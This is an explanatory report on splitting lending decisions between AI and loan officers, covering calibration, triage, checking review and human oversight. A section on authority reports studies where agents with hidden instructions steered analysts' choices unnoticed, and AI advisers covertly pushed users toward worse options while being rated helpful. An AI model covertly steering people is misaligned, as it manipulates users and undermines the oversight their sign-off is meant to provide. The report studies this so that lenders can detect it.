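The two rates used by Chanda and colleagues are simpler, but they need a right answer for every case. They would suit a question such as who really owns a firm, but they suit default less well because it depends partly on chance. They also need many cases, because staff rarely face bad advice on something they would have got right. The dermatologists did so in only 48 of their 736 decisions. The lender could add more files on which the AI is wrong, but it would have to tell the officers how common errors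 are in the test, or it would be measuring their trust in a different AI.

The results can point to a cause, and different causes need different remedies.

| Result | Likely cause | What the lender can try |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided estimates are sound, but officers barely move towards the AI | Too little trust in the AI | Show them the AI's record on similar loans |
| Unaided estimates are too extreme: of firms rated at 2%, 8% default | Overconfidence | Show each officer his own record |
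| Estimates rise when they should fall | Double counting | Mark which of the AI's reasons come from documents the officer has read |
| Estimates are sound, but officers refuse at a lower risk when the AI says "refuse" | Fear of blame | Review defaults in the same way whether or not the officer followed the AI |
| Officers drop sound estimates for bad advice | Too much trust in the AI | Show them the kinds of file on which the AI fails |

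Once the lender has the fitted formula, it can also do the weighting itself, by collecting each officer's estimate before he sees the AI's and then combining the two. Some evidence for this kind of pooling comes from medicine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which combined human and AI answers were more accurate than either alone because the two made different errors. However, an officer who knows how the formula works may exaggerate his estimate to get the decision he wants. Agarwal and colleagues leave this response for future research.

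## Splitting cases between the AI and people

Correcting how officers use the AI's predictions is slow. A lender can instead let the AI decide the cases where officers would do worse, and send officers only the rest. This approach, called selective automation, needs a rule for sorting the cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal and colleagues, revised August 2026) provides one for yes-or-no questions whose answers someone can later check, such as whether the person who signed a loan application owns the firm.

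### Comparing people with the AI, one assessment at a time

For each case, the AI gives an assessment x, the probability that the answer is yes. If x is calibrated and the AI picks the more likely answer, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. At x = 0.8 it answers yes and is right 80% of the time. At x = 0.1 it answers no and is right 90% of the time.

The lender then measures V(x), the share of cases that officers get right when they see an assessment of x. The AI should decide the cases where V(x) is below the larger of x and 1 − x, and officers should decide the rest.

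V(x) includes the effects of the officers' private information, their effort and their mistakes in weighing evidence, so the lender doesn't have to measure them separately. If V(x) is lower than the AI's accuracy, officers must be using the assessment badly, since they could do better by copying it.

The figures in this example are invented.

| AI assessment (x) | Share of cases | AI alone is right | Officers who see x are right, V(x) | Who should decide |
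|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40% | 50% | 68% | Officer |
| 0.80 | 30% | 80% | 78% | AI |
| 0.98 | 30% | 98% | 92% | AI |

Across all cases, the AI alone is right 73.4% of the time, and officers who see its assessments are right 78.2% of the time. A lender that compared only these averages would give every case to the officers. Splitting the cases leads to the right decision 80.6% of the time and removes 60% of the officers' caseload.

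The rule is easy to adjust for the cost of an officer's time. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), which studies when a system should consult an expert, requires the expected reduction in losses to exceed the expert's fee. If a review costs $20 and a wrong answer costs $500, the officer has to be at least four percentage points more accurate than the AI. In the example, he is 18 points more accurate on the cases at 0.5.

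The lender must also choose how much of the AI's assessment to show on the cases it sends to officers. The best choice depends on whether V is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards. Suppose the lender blurred the assessments, so that officers saw 0.65 on an equal mix of cases at 0.5 and 0.8. If V is convex, V(0.65) is at most 73%, the average of 68% and 78%, so blurring can't help and the lender should show the exact figure. V may not be convex if confident assessments make officers stop working. Hiding some of the AI's confidence can then raise accuracy, for the same reason that an imperfect AI can.

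The method assumes that officers' accuracy depends on the AI's assessment only through the probability it conveys, and not on the wording or the mix of cases behind an average. If this holds, a lender can measure V once and then predict how well untried arrangements would work.

### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested these predictions by having people judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. In July 2024, 1,501 American adults recruited online each judged 30 statements with help from GPT-4o, then a leading model. GPT-4o had no internet access, but participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and had a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. They knew that about 65% of the statements were true.

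People who saw the AI's assessments were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. However, the results differed greatly between cases. When the AI's probability was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they were right less often than the AI would have been. The estimated V was close to convex.

The researchers used these results to design four policies and predict their accuracy. In September they tested the four policies and the original arrangement on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each policy. They had filed the plan for this second stage on 30 August, according to their registry entry, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024).

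| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's assessment | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three signals (likely false, uncertain, likely true) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without the assessment | 74.8% | 74.7% |
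| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see the assessment | 75.1% | 74.9% |

All the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The largest error was for people working without the AI. They did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also slightly easier for people. When the researchers recalculated the predictions from second-stage data, that error grew to 2.0 points and the other errors were at most 0.5 points.

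The best split was 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide everything with the AI's help, and 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. It also reduced the average time people spent per statement from 45 seconds to 20, counting automated statements as zero.

When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its assessment on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). V is nearly flat in the middle range, so people do about as well whether they see 0.45, 0.6 or nothing. The assessment is much more useful if a person has to decide every case, perhaps because the law requires it. It then added about 3.5 points, and the three simple signals worked as well as exact probabilities.

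The researchers also calculated that if a lender collected each person's own estimate and combined it with the AI's, the best formula would have been right 75.3% of the time. Splitting the cases was right almost as often, and it gives people no reason to exaggerate their estimates.

### Why people did worse on the confident cases

The participants were too sure of their own evidence. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. In the two-weight formula that Agarwal and colleagues had fitted to radiologists, the participants put a weight of about 1.6 on their own evidence and 0.8 on the AI's, both much higher than the radiologists' weights. The researchers estimate that removing overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting the weight on the AI's assessment by only 0.1. They suggest that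 professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. They did not plan this analysis in advance, and two experiments are too few to establish the pattern.

An organisation might try to offset the weak response by exaggerating the AI's confidence, for example by reporting certainty whenever x is at least 0.75. If people believed the exaggerated figures, accuracy without automation would rise to a predicted 74.7%. Once they had learned what the figures meant, it would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for honest figures.

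Crowding out occurred but did little harm. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it 100% likely to be true than when the AI rated it 50% likely. But seeing the AI's assessments reduced the accuracy of people's own evidence by an estimated 0.1 points on average. The clearest loss, 2.7 points, was on statements the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true. Crowding out may be worse for loan officers, though, because the experiment was a short online task with a bonus for each right answer.

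### What a better AI leaves for people

If V describes people and not a particular AI, a lender that buys a new model can reuse V and needs only the new model's calibrated assessments. Agarwal and colleagues did this on 5,000 of the statements with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which had access to web search.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
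| People decide everything and see the assessment | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best split | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, people still get about one statement in seven, but the split improves accuracy over the AI alone by only 0.4 points, down from 2.3 with GPT-4o. The gain is smaller because the newer model is rarely unsure, and people are only slightly better than it on most of the statements they still get. An organisation now has to send people about 35 statements to get one extra right answer, up from about 20. At $20 a review, each extra right answer costs roughly $700, up from roughly $400.

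Having a person decide every case would now raise the share of wrong answers from 13.6% to 17.0%, so a rule that people must approve everything would add one error for every four the AI makes.

This calculation used no new participants and assumes that people would react to a 0.9 from the new model as they did to a 0.9 from the old one. The true role for people may be even smaller, since 12 of the 20 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. On the other hand, an officer who has walked through the workshop has more private information than someone searching the web for facts, who has little that an AI with web search lacks. The officer's V(x) may therefore stay above the AI's accuracy over a wider range.

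### Triage and limited staff time

Computer scientists call the same problem algorithmic triage, or "learning to defer" when a system learns which cases to pass to an expert. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) uses separate predictions of whether the algorithm and the doctor will misjudge a medical image. It ranks the cases by a score, gives the algorithm a chosen share from the top, and divides all the human effort among the rest.

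This last step can matter a lot. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applications and 500 hours of officers' time, or half an hour per application. If the AI decides 600, the officers have 75 minutes for each of the other 400. A lender that measured V(x) when officers had half an hour will underestimate how well they do with more time, and may automate too much.

*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) proves that, for a given AI and a given share of cases sent to people, the best policy sends them the cases where the AI's expected error exceeds the human's by more than a threshold. The lender can use anything it knows about a case to estimate these errors. If two applications have the same x but one comes from an industry the officer knows well, the best policy may send that one to the officer and leave the other to the AI.

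The amount of time staff have also varies from day to day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model that can pass questions to a limited number of human experts, so whether a question is worth passing on depends partly on how busy they are. A lender with a long queue should raise its threshold and send officers only the cases on which they are much better than the AI.

### When the person chooses what to hand over

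Sometimes a person chooses which decisions to hand to an AI without using the AI's assessment of each case, and doesn't review what it does with them. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies how to build an AI for this arrangement. The person has to make the same choice for all cases that look alike to her, even if the AI does well on some of them and badly on others.

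One of their examples is easy to adapt to lending. The loan officer sees only the type of firm applying, and the AI sees only which of four patterns the firm's accounts follow. The table shows the right loan for each combination, in thousands of dollars. All combinations are equally common.

| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 | Pattern 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Cafés | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
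| Franchises | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Garages | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The loss is the square of the difference between the loan made and the right loan. The officer is always right about franchises. For any other type of firm, his best offer is the average, $12,000, which gives an average loss of 272.

An AI designed to do as well as possible by itself offers the average for each pattern: 14, 12, 40 and 10. The officer hands over everything except franchises, and their average joint loss is 54.5. The AI's offers are too high for the firms it handles because the averages include franchises, which the officer handles. If the designer leaves franchises out, the offers become about 5.3, 2.7, 40 and 0, and the joint loss falls to 5.3.

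The redesigned AI would do worse alone, with an average loss of 268 instead of 202. A lender that compared the two on all its past applications would therefore buy the wrong one. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the AI that performs best alone can be worse by an arbitrarily large margin when working with people.

They also prove that finding the best design is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every version of the problem. A natural shortcut is to release an AI, see which cases people give it, redesign it for those, and repeat. This process always settles on a design, sometimes one far from the best, though in simulations with many features it usually came close. A vendor may also have different aims from the lender. Greenwood and colleagues show that an AI designed for people to use as widely as possible can serve them worse than one they use for fewer cases.

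In this model, the officer knows whether he or the AI does better on each type of firm. A real officer may not know this if he doesn't hear about a default until two years later.

### Uneven reliability

It is hard to learn where an AI is reliable when its performance differs sharply between tasks that seem alike. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) assumes the AI knows the right answers at scattered points and estimates everything between them, so its expected error is larger in longer gaps.

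Gans compares this to a bridge whose supports are alternately 2 and 8 metres apart. The average gap is 5 metres, but someone crossing it spends 80% of the walk over the long gaps, so she experiences an average gap of 6.8 metres. If she would accept an average of up to 6, the 5-metre figure would mislead her into thinking the bridge was acceptable. Similarly, a benchmark that gives every topic equal weight can make an AI look more reliable than its users will find it. Doubling the number of supports shortens the gaps to 1 and 4 metres, but she still spends 80% of the walk over the longer ones. He uses this to explain why surprising failures persist as average scores improve.

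Knowing which tasks an AI is unreliable on can be very valuable. Suppose a user just breaks even by using the AI on every task, because the losses from its bad answers cancel the gains from its good ones. By Gans's formulas, if she could see how reliable it was on each task, she would use it on about 60% of them and get about a third of the value of an AI that was always right. The benefit of knowing this shrinks as the AI improves, because there are fewer bad cases to avoid.

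People who learn from experience which cases the AI handles well can miss its later improvements. If the officers stop using the AI for farm loans because an early version handled them badly, they will never discover that a later version handles them well. The lender can avoid this by running each new version on a random sample of the cases that officers decide, without showing them the results, and later comparing its answers with theirs.

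### What can make the split wrong

Poor calibration does the most direct damage. In the invented example, suppose the answer is yes in only 60% of the cases the AI rates at 0.8. The lender still automates those cases, and overall accuracy falls from 80.6% to 74.6%. Officers who saw the correct figure of 0.6 might have been right on about 70% of them. A lender that has past assessments and the true answers can correct the AI's probabilities by replacing each one with the share of such cases in which the answer was yes. This is harder for default than for ownership, because the lender never learns whether refused applicants would have defaulted. The correction may also stop working when the vendor updates the model or fraudsters change their methods.

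An AI can also be calibrated on average but overconfident about one group. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 applications a 0.98 probability of yes, and the answer is yes for 891 of 900 shops but only 89 of 100 farms. The total is exactly 98%, so checking the average would not reveal the problem. If officers are right about 92% of the farms, they should decide those, although the rule gives all 1,000 applications to the AI. The lender should check calibration separately for each kind of firm it can distinguish.

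Staff may also behave differently depending on which cases they receive. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists changes in expert behaviour among the things its analysis leaves out, and Agarwal and colleagues criticise triage research in general for the same omission. They consider a policy under which the AI accepts every statement it rates above 0.58 and people judge the rest without seeing its assessments. If people behaved as they did when they saw the full mix of statements, they would be right 61.2% of the time. But people who know that the statements most likely to be true have been removed will be less ready to believe the others, and V predicts that they would be right 65.3% of the time.

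The experiment did not include that policy, but the three-signal policy is a similar test. People judged the statements labelled likely false with 73% accuracy, compared with the 61% forecast from their behaviour without any signal. A lender should therefore tell its officers how the mix has changed. It should also measure V again after some months, since eight statements per policy are too few to show how people change when they see only doubtful cases all day.

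A related problem arises when the officer and the AI use some of the same evidence. An assessment of 0.5 might cover cases that are all uncertain, or it might blur together cases the AI rates near 1 and cases it rates near 0. The average is the same, but an officer who reads the same accounts as the AI would do far better on the mixture. If the lender always shows exact assessments, it has measured V directly under those conditions and can rely on it. Before it hides or blurs any of them, it should test whether V still holds.

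Finally, the basic rule counts every mistake equally. Suppose that lending to someone who does not own the firm costs $90,000 and refusing a true owner costs $10,000. Of 100 applications at x = 0.98, two are false. The AI accepts all 100, and its two mistakes cost the lender $180,000. Officers make eight mistakes. If they accept one false application and refuse seven true owners, their mistakes cost $160,000, so they should decide these cases even though they are less accurate.

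Agarwal and colleagues note that the method still works if the lender uses another measure instead of accuracy, such as cost, as long as it also depends only on x. The lender then has to record separately how often officers wrongly accept and wrongly refuse at each assessment, which takes more data than a single accuracy rate. The lender also needs different thresholds for loans of different sizes. An assessment of 0.98 may be enough for the AI to renew a $20,000 loan alone, but the same 2% risk on a $2 million loan would easily justify the cost of an officer's visit.

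## Checking whether the person who signs is really deciding

If a loan officer approves whatever the AI recommends without studying the file, he has only formal authority and the AI has real authority. The lender can't see this in its loan records, since his signature appears on the loan either way.

### Limited attention

Agrawal and colleagues included this problem in their 2018 model of hidden opportunities and hidden costs. In the model, an officer has formal authority over many kinds of case and chooses which kinds to watch. The AI's prediction alone determines the decision in the kinds he doesn't watch. The more kinds he watches, the smaller the share of hidden costs he catches in each.

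Suppose, as before, that a full loan earns $10,000 in a good state and nothing in a bad one, and that a safe loan earns $6,000. The AI always predicts the state correctly, so the officer is useful only when the state is good and the loan has a hidden cost. Each month the lender gets ten applications of each of three kinds, and on average one application in each group of ten has both a good state and a hidden cost.

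| Kind of loan | Hidden cost | What the full loan earns if nobody notices | Gain from switching to the safe loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | $5,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Equipment | $8,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| New premises | $14,000 | −$4,000 | $10,000 |

The officer catches 90% of hidden costs if he watches one kind of loan, 70% if he watches two and 50% if he watches all three.

| Kinds he watches | Monthly gain from his judgment |
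|---|---|
| New premises | 0.9 × $10,000 = $9,000 |
| New premises and equipment | 0.7 × $14,000 = $9,800 |
| All three | 0.5 × $15,000 = $7,500 |

The loan officer does best by leaving renewals to the AI, even though he would catch hidden costs there that the AI misses. If he watched renewals too, he would gain $500 on them but lose $2,800 on the other loans, because his catch rate would fall from 70% to 50%. Under Proposition 3 in the 2018 paper, the officer watches the kinds of case where his judgment is worth most, down to some cut-off, and the AI has real authority over the rest. His judgment would still improve decisions on cases just below the cut-off.

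Greater complexity can increase the share of decisions the AI controls. Agrawal and colleagues define greater complexity as high-value cases becoming more common relative to low-value ones. Suppose the thirty applications are now 6 renewals, 8 equipment loans and 16 loans for new premises. The officer gains $14,400 a month if he watches only loans for new premises, and $13,440 if he watches equipment loans too. He therefore drops equipment loans, and the AI now controls 14 applications a month instead of 10. Proposition 5 states the general result, though the paper omits the proof and refers to an unpublished manuscript from 1994. A higher catch rate is worth more when the officer's most valuable cases are more common, so he gives up the least valuable cases he was watching to get it.

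A better AI can have the same effect. If the AI delivers a prediction a fraction p of the time, the officer's judgment adds this much to an average application of a given kind:

½z[pC(S + Δ − R) + (1 − p)O(R + Δ + r − 2S)].

The frequency of hidden costs is z, which is also the frequency of hidden opportunities. Δ is their size, and C and O are the shares of hidden costs and hidden opportunities that the officer catches. R and r are the full loan's payoffs in the two states, and S is the safe loan's payoff. Suppose z is 0.2, the mix of loans is the original one, and the officer catches 70% of hidden opportunities in whatever he watches. When p is 0.4, he does best by watching all three kinds of loan, which gains $11,820 a month, against $11,480 for two. When p reaches 1, he does best to stop watching renewals. By Proposition 4, better prediction widens the AI's share if it doesn't make the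 officer's judgment more valuable in the kind of case at the cut-off. If it does, the AI's share can widen or narrow.

So real authority can move to the AI when the vendor improves it or the mix of applications changes, without anyone at the lender choosing to move it. In this economic model, the shift is also good for the lender, because the officer has exactly the lender's aims and knows where his attention is most valuable.

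### When checking isn't worth the officer's effort

An officer may neglect cases that the lender wants him to check, because checking them takes his own effort. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task himself or give it to an AI and then choose how carefully to check its answer. If he catches an error, he redoes the task himself. He bears the full burden of his own effort but gains less from a right answer than his employer does.

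The next example uses the figures from the paper's main illustration, converted into dollars. The officer must establish who owns a firm. He is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A right answer is worth $140 more than a wrong one to him and $260 more to the lender. Doing the file himself costs him $20 in effort, and the lender bears 30% of the cost of his effort, perhaps through higher pay.

Signing the AI's answer without reading it saves him $20 of effort and loses him $14 (10% of $140), so he doesn't read it. The lender saves $6 but loses $26 (10% of $260), so it is $20 worse off. His skill at finding the AI's errors determines whether he checks.

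| Errors he could catch with full effort | Errors he chooses to catch | Right answers | Change in the lender's payoff per file, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | None | 65% | −$20 |
| 38% | 25% | 72% | −$5 |
| 67% | 59% | 80% | +$17 |

All three officers handle files equally well on their own, so a lender that chose its reviewers by their records from before it had AI couldn't tell them apart.

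The model also predicts sudden changes in the checker's behavior. Suppose each file costs the weakest checker only $13 of effort. If the AI is right 65% of the time, he does every file himself, because signing without doing the work would lose him $14. If the AI improves to 66%, signing loses him only $12.60, so he stops doing the work and the share of right answers falls from 75% to 66%.

Paying for checks helps, though not always enough. At the original $20, the weakest checker would make a full check for just over $5. The check is worth about $8 to the lender, but the lender is still $17 worse off than if the checker had done the file himself. Training him to find errors could be worth more.

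These losses depend on the AI being less accurate than the officer. If it is at least as accurate, then in this model letting him sign without reading the file never leaves the lender worse off than it was without AI, though he might catch more errors if he checked. As AI improves, it is likely to match or exceed the officer's accuracy on more of a lender's routine files.

Some early evidence suggests that skill at checking matters. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals took the same data-science hiring test with the same AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and they finished less of the test. The study is too small to establish how large these differences are.

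### A randomised trial with professional analysts

In both models, the officer knows when he has left a decision to the AI. A trial that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026 suggests that people often don't know, or at least don't report it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions themselves. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 professionals trained in estimating cause and effect from data.

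Each analyst spent about an hour using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five choices they had to make, each between two defensible options. The last column of the table gives a similar choice that an AI might make when it drafts a loan memo.

| Choice | Options in the trial | Similar choice in a loan memo |
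|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | Profit or cash flow |
| How to compare | Adjust for differences in levels, or compare changes over time | Compare the firm with similar firms or with its own past |
| Which farms to cover | All members, or only enrolled farms | The whole group of companies or only the borrower |
| How to weight them | By production, or each farm equally | Favour the latest year or count all years equally |
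| What to recommend | Expand the service or end it | Lend or refuse |

For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. The agent had instructions, hidden from the analysts, to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the first four choices, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. An analyst who ignored the agent would have matched it half the time by chance. The analysts chose an option 86% of the time when the agent preferred it and 14% of the time when the agent preferred the other, a difference of 72 percentage points. If every choice was either fully the agent's or fully the analyst's, the agent determined 72% of them.

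The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But the four earlier preferences together predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This second analysis was not planned in advance. If its result is correct, a lender that checks only how often officers accept the AI's final recommendation could miss most of the AI's influence, because the choices made while preparing the memo have already largely determined the recommendation.

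The analysts' own accounts revealed little of this. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They could accurately recall most of their decisions, so poor memory was not the problem.

Asking users whether they are happy with an AI doesn't reveal its influence either. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions. Two types of adviser had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. In the financial decisions, these advisers shifted people's preferences towards the worse option by up to 38 percentage points, yet 87% of participants called one type helpful and 79% said the same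 of the other.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade-press report, notes that the Anthropic trial tested only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience. The researchers registered their plan after 17 participants had started. A loan officer who knows his clients might resist the agent more.

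Unlike an ordinary agent, this one also had instructions to take a side. That may matter less than it seems, since an agent without such instructions chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. An agent can therefore have consistent preferences that nobody deliberately gave it, though it may argue for them less persistently.

Anthropic also has an interest in the subject. It sells the agent it tested, and it promotes research on AI safety, which a striking result about human oversight would support. These interests favor different results, but a replication by researchers with no stake in the product would be more convincing.

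Following the agent was not a mistake in this trial, because both options were reasonable. Some analysts may have considered its arguments and been persuaded, rather than followed it without thinking. The agents may even have improved the work. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it, although the people who worked without AI may have differed in other ways. The trial shows who had real authority, meaning who determined the choices, but not whether the choices were good.

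### Tests a lender can run

Override rates are the easiest place to start, because most lenders already have the data. A low rate might mean that the AI is good or that nobody is reading the files, so the lender has to compare it with the AI's error rate. If the AI is wrong about ownership in 8% of files and an officer overrides it in 1%, he can't be correcting more than one error in eight, even if every override is right. The lender should make this comparison separately for each kind of loan, because the attention model predicts that officers will neglect whole kinds of case, and an average would hide that.

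Huang and colleagues show how to estimate the share of errors caught from three accuracy rates:

share caught = (accuracy with AI − AI's accuracy) / ((1 − AI's accuracy) × officer's accuracy alone).

If officers are right 90% of the time alone, the AI is right 92% of the time and officers using it are right 93% of the time, they catch about 14% of its errors. The formula assumes that officers never overturn a correct answer. If they sometimes do, it understates the share of errors they catch. The formula also needs a lot of data. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with one radiologist who fully matched the experts on 17 of 38 cases alone and 15 with AI. The AI matched them on 14, so the estimate that he caught 9% of its errors rests on a difference of one case.

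Time per case can show that a review was impossible. An officer who signs 240 files in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, which isn't enough to read a set of accounts. But a long review doesn't prove that he made the decision. The analysts in the Anthropic trial worked for about an hour and still mostly followed the agent. An officer who knows his manager tracks review times can also leave a file open while he does something else. Checking whether he spends longer on applications where the AI's confidence is low may be more useful.

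The most direct way to measure the AI's influence is to vary its recommendation at random. The lender picks a choice where it would accept either option, such as repayment over five years or seven, and has the AI recommend one at random. Suppose the officers choose five years in 80 of the 100 applications where the AI recommends five, and in 30 of the 100 where it recommends seven. The recommendation then changed about half of the decisions, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% to 62%. With only 20 applications in each group, the interval would run from about 23% to 77%.

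The lender should tell officers that it runs such tests, without saying on which files, and make sure that no client gets unsuitable terms because of a test. It should also vary the earlier choices in the memo, such as which firms the AI uses for comparison, since the agents in the trial had most influence over those choices. A large effect means that the AI has real authority over that choice, not that the officers are doing badly. The lender can then decide whether it wants the AI to have that authority.

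Finally, officers can write down their view and their reasons before they see the AI's. Reasons written afterwards are poor evidence, as the 15% figure shows. In 77% of the choices in the trial, the agent stated its position before the analyst took one, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick suggests noting one's own preference first, asking the agent for the best argument against it, and recording which alternatives the agent proposed and which the person examined.

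Someone who writes down a view first may still abandon it. Analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed. The lender would at least have a record of each switch and could check whether switching led to better loans. Because writing a separate view takes time, the lender could require one on only a random tenth of applications.

A second signature adds less than it appears to if both officers use the same AI. An agent that nearly always favors the same options will push both officers toward them, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The second officer should form his view from the documents before he reads the memo or consults the agent.

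### Legal duties of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes enabling the overseers to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, but may not include assessing a company for a loan.

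These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and credit assessment, according to The National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers the chapter's first three sections, which contain the oversight duties.

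A lender can give an officer the training, the authority and a button to stop the system, and he may still approve every decision it makes. The duty only guarantees that he could take control of a decision. It still has some value in that case, because someone can stop the system when a fault becomes obvious, and a client who disputes a refusal can ask a person to look again.

The duty could do harm if the lender responded by making one officer study every application. In the first example, watching all three kinds of loan reduces the gain from his judgment from $9,800 a month to $7,500. Two officers, one watching new premises and the other watching equipment and renewals, would together gain $12,500 a month, but that is only $2,700 more than one officer gains by ignoring renewals. The difference probably wouldn't cover the second officer's salary, so the lender would be employing him mainly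 to comply with the rule.

Making the officer personally responsible has a different effect. In the ownership example, a wrong answer costs him $140. If it cost him more than $200, he would do the work himself, because signing without reading would lose him more than the $20 of effort it saves. A penalty could raise the cost that far, but it would have to be the same for errors he approved and errors he made himself, or he might become afraid to overrule the AI.

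KIberblick reports that the Anthropic trial's researchers consider their conclusion uncomfortable for organisations, which treat a signature as evidence of independent judgment. They recommend that teams decide which decisions really need a person's own judgment and set aside time for those. For a lender, that could mean having officers fully and independently review loans for new premises and, where the law allows, openly acknowledging that the AI decides renewals. A regulator would learn more about whether officers were deciding the remaining loans from a randomised test of the AI's recommendations than from the signatures.

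## Moving authority in stages and keeping human skill

When its AI improves, a lender will have to reconsider how to divide authority between the AI and its loan officers. Handing over authority in stages lets officers catch some of the AI's errors while the lender collects evidence about its performance. If the lender hands over authority all at once, it may learn about those errors from its clients.

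Utah is trying this with prescriptions. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced a one-year pilot there that lets an AI prescribe acne treatment to adults without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only among preapproved treatments, and the pilot excludes oral medicines and severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | Who has the final say | What physicians do |
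|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The first 100 | A physician | Approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Review | Up to 500 | The AI | Check every prescription afterwards |
| Sampling | Everyone after that | The AI | Check a sample |

Accounts of the stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician approving each prescription in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company, describes two physicians independently approving each prescription, then reviews at least weekly, and finally a 10% sample each month plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

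The company remains liable as the AI gains authority. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. The company therefore has a reason to keep checking even where the schedule lets it check less.

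### What an error-free trial proves

Suppose the AI makes errors in 3% of cases. The chance that it makes none in 100 cases is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A clean run of 100 is therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 3%, but it can't show that the rate is much lower. After n cases without an error, the highest plausible error rate at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

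| Cases without an error | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A lender can use the error rate it can tolerate to work out how many of the AI's cases to check before it stops checking. Suppose an officer's check of who owns a firm costs $20 and catches every error. If an error on a small renewal costs $2,000, the check is worth making only when the AI's error rate is above 1%. Checking about 300 cases without finding an error, at a cost of $6,000, would justify stopping. If an error on a large loan costs $90,000, the check is worth making whenever the AI's error rate is above one in 4,500. The lender would need to check about 13,500 cases without finding an error to show that the AI is better than that, which would cost $270,000. It can therefore give the AI authority over small decisions much sooner than over large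 ones.

Nolla's targets don't require a clean run. The company says that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its AI's recommendations in earlier cases. An AI with a true agreement rate of 96% would meet a target of 95 agreements in 100 cases about 79% of the time, so it would fail roughly one trial in five by chance. An AI with a true rate of 90% would pass about 6% of the time. The target distinguishes the two AIs reasonably well, even with only 100 patients.

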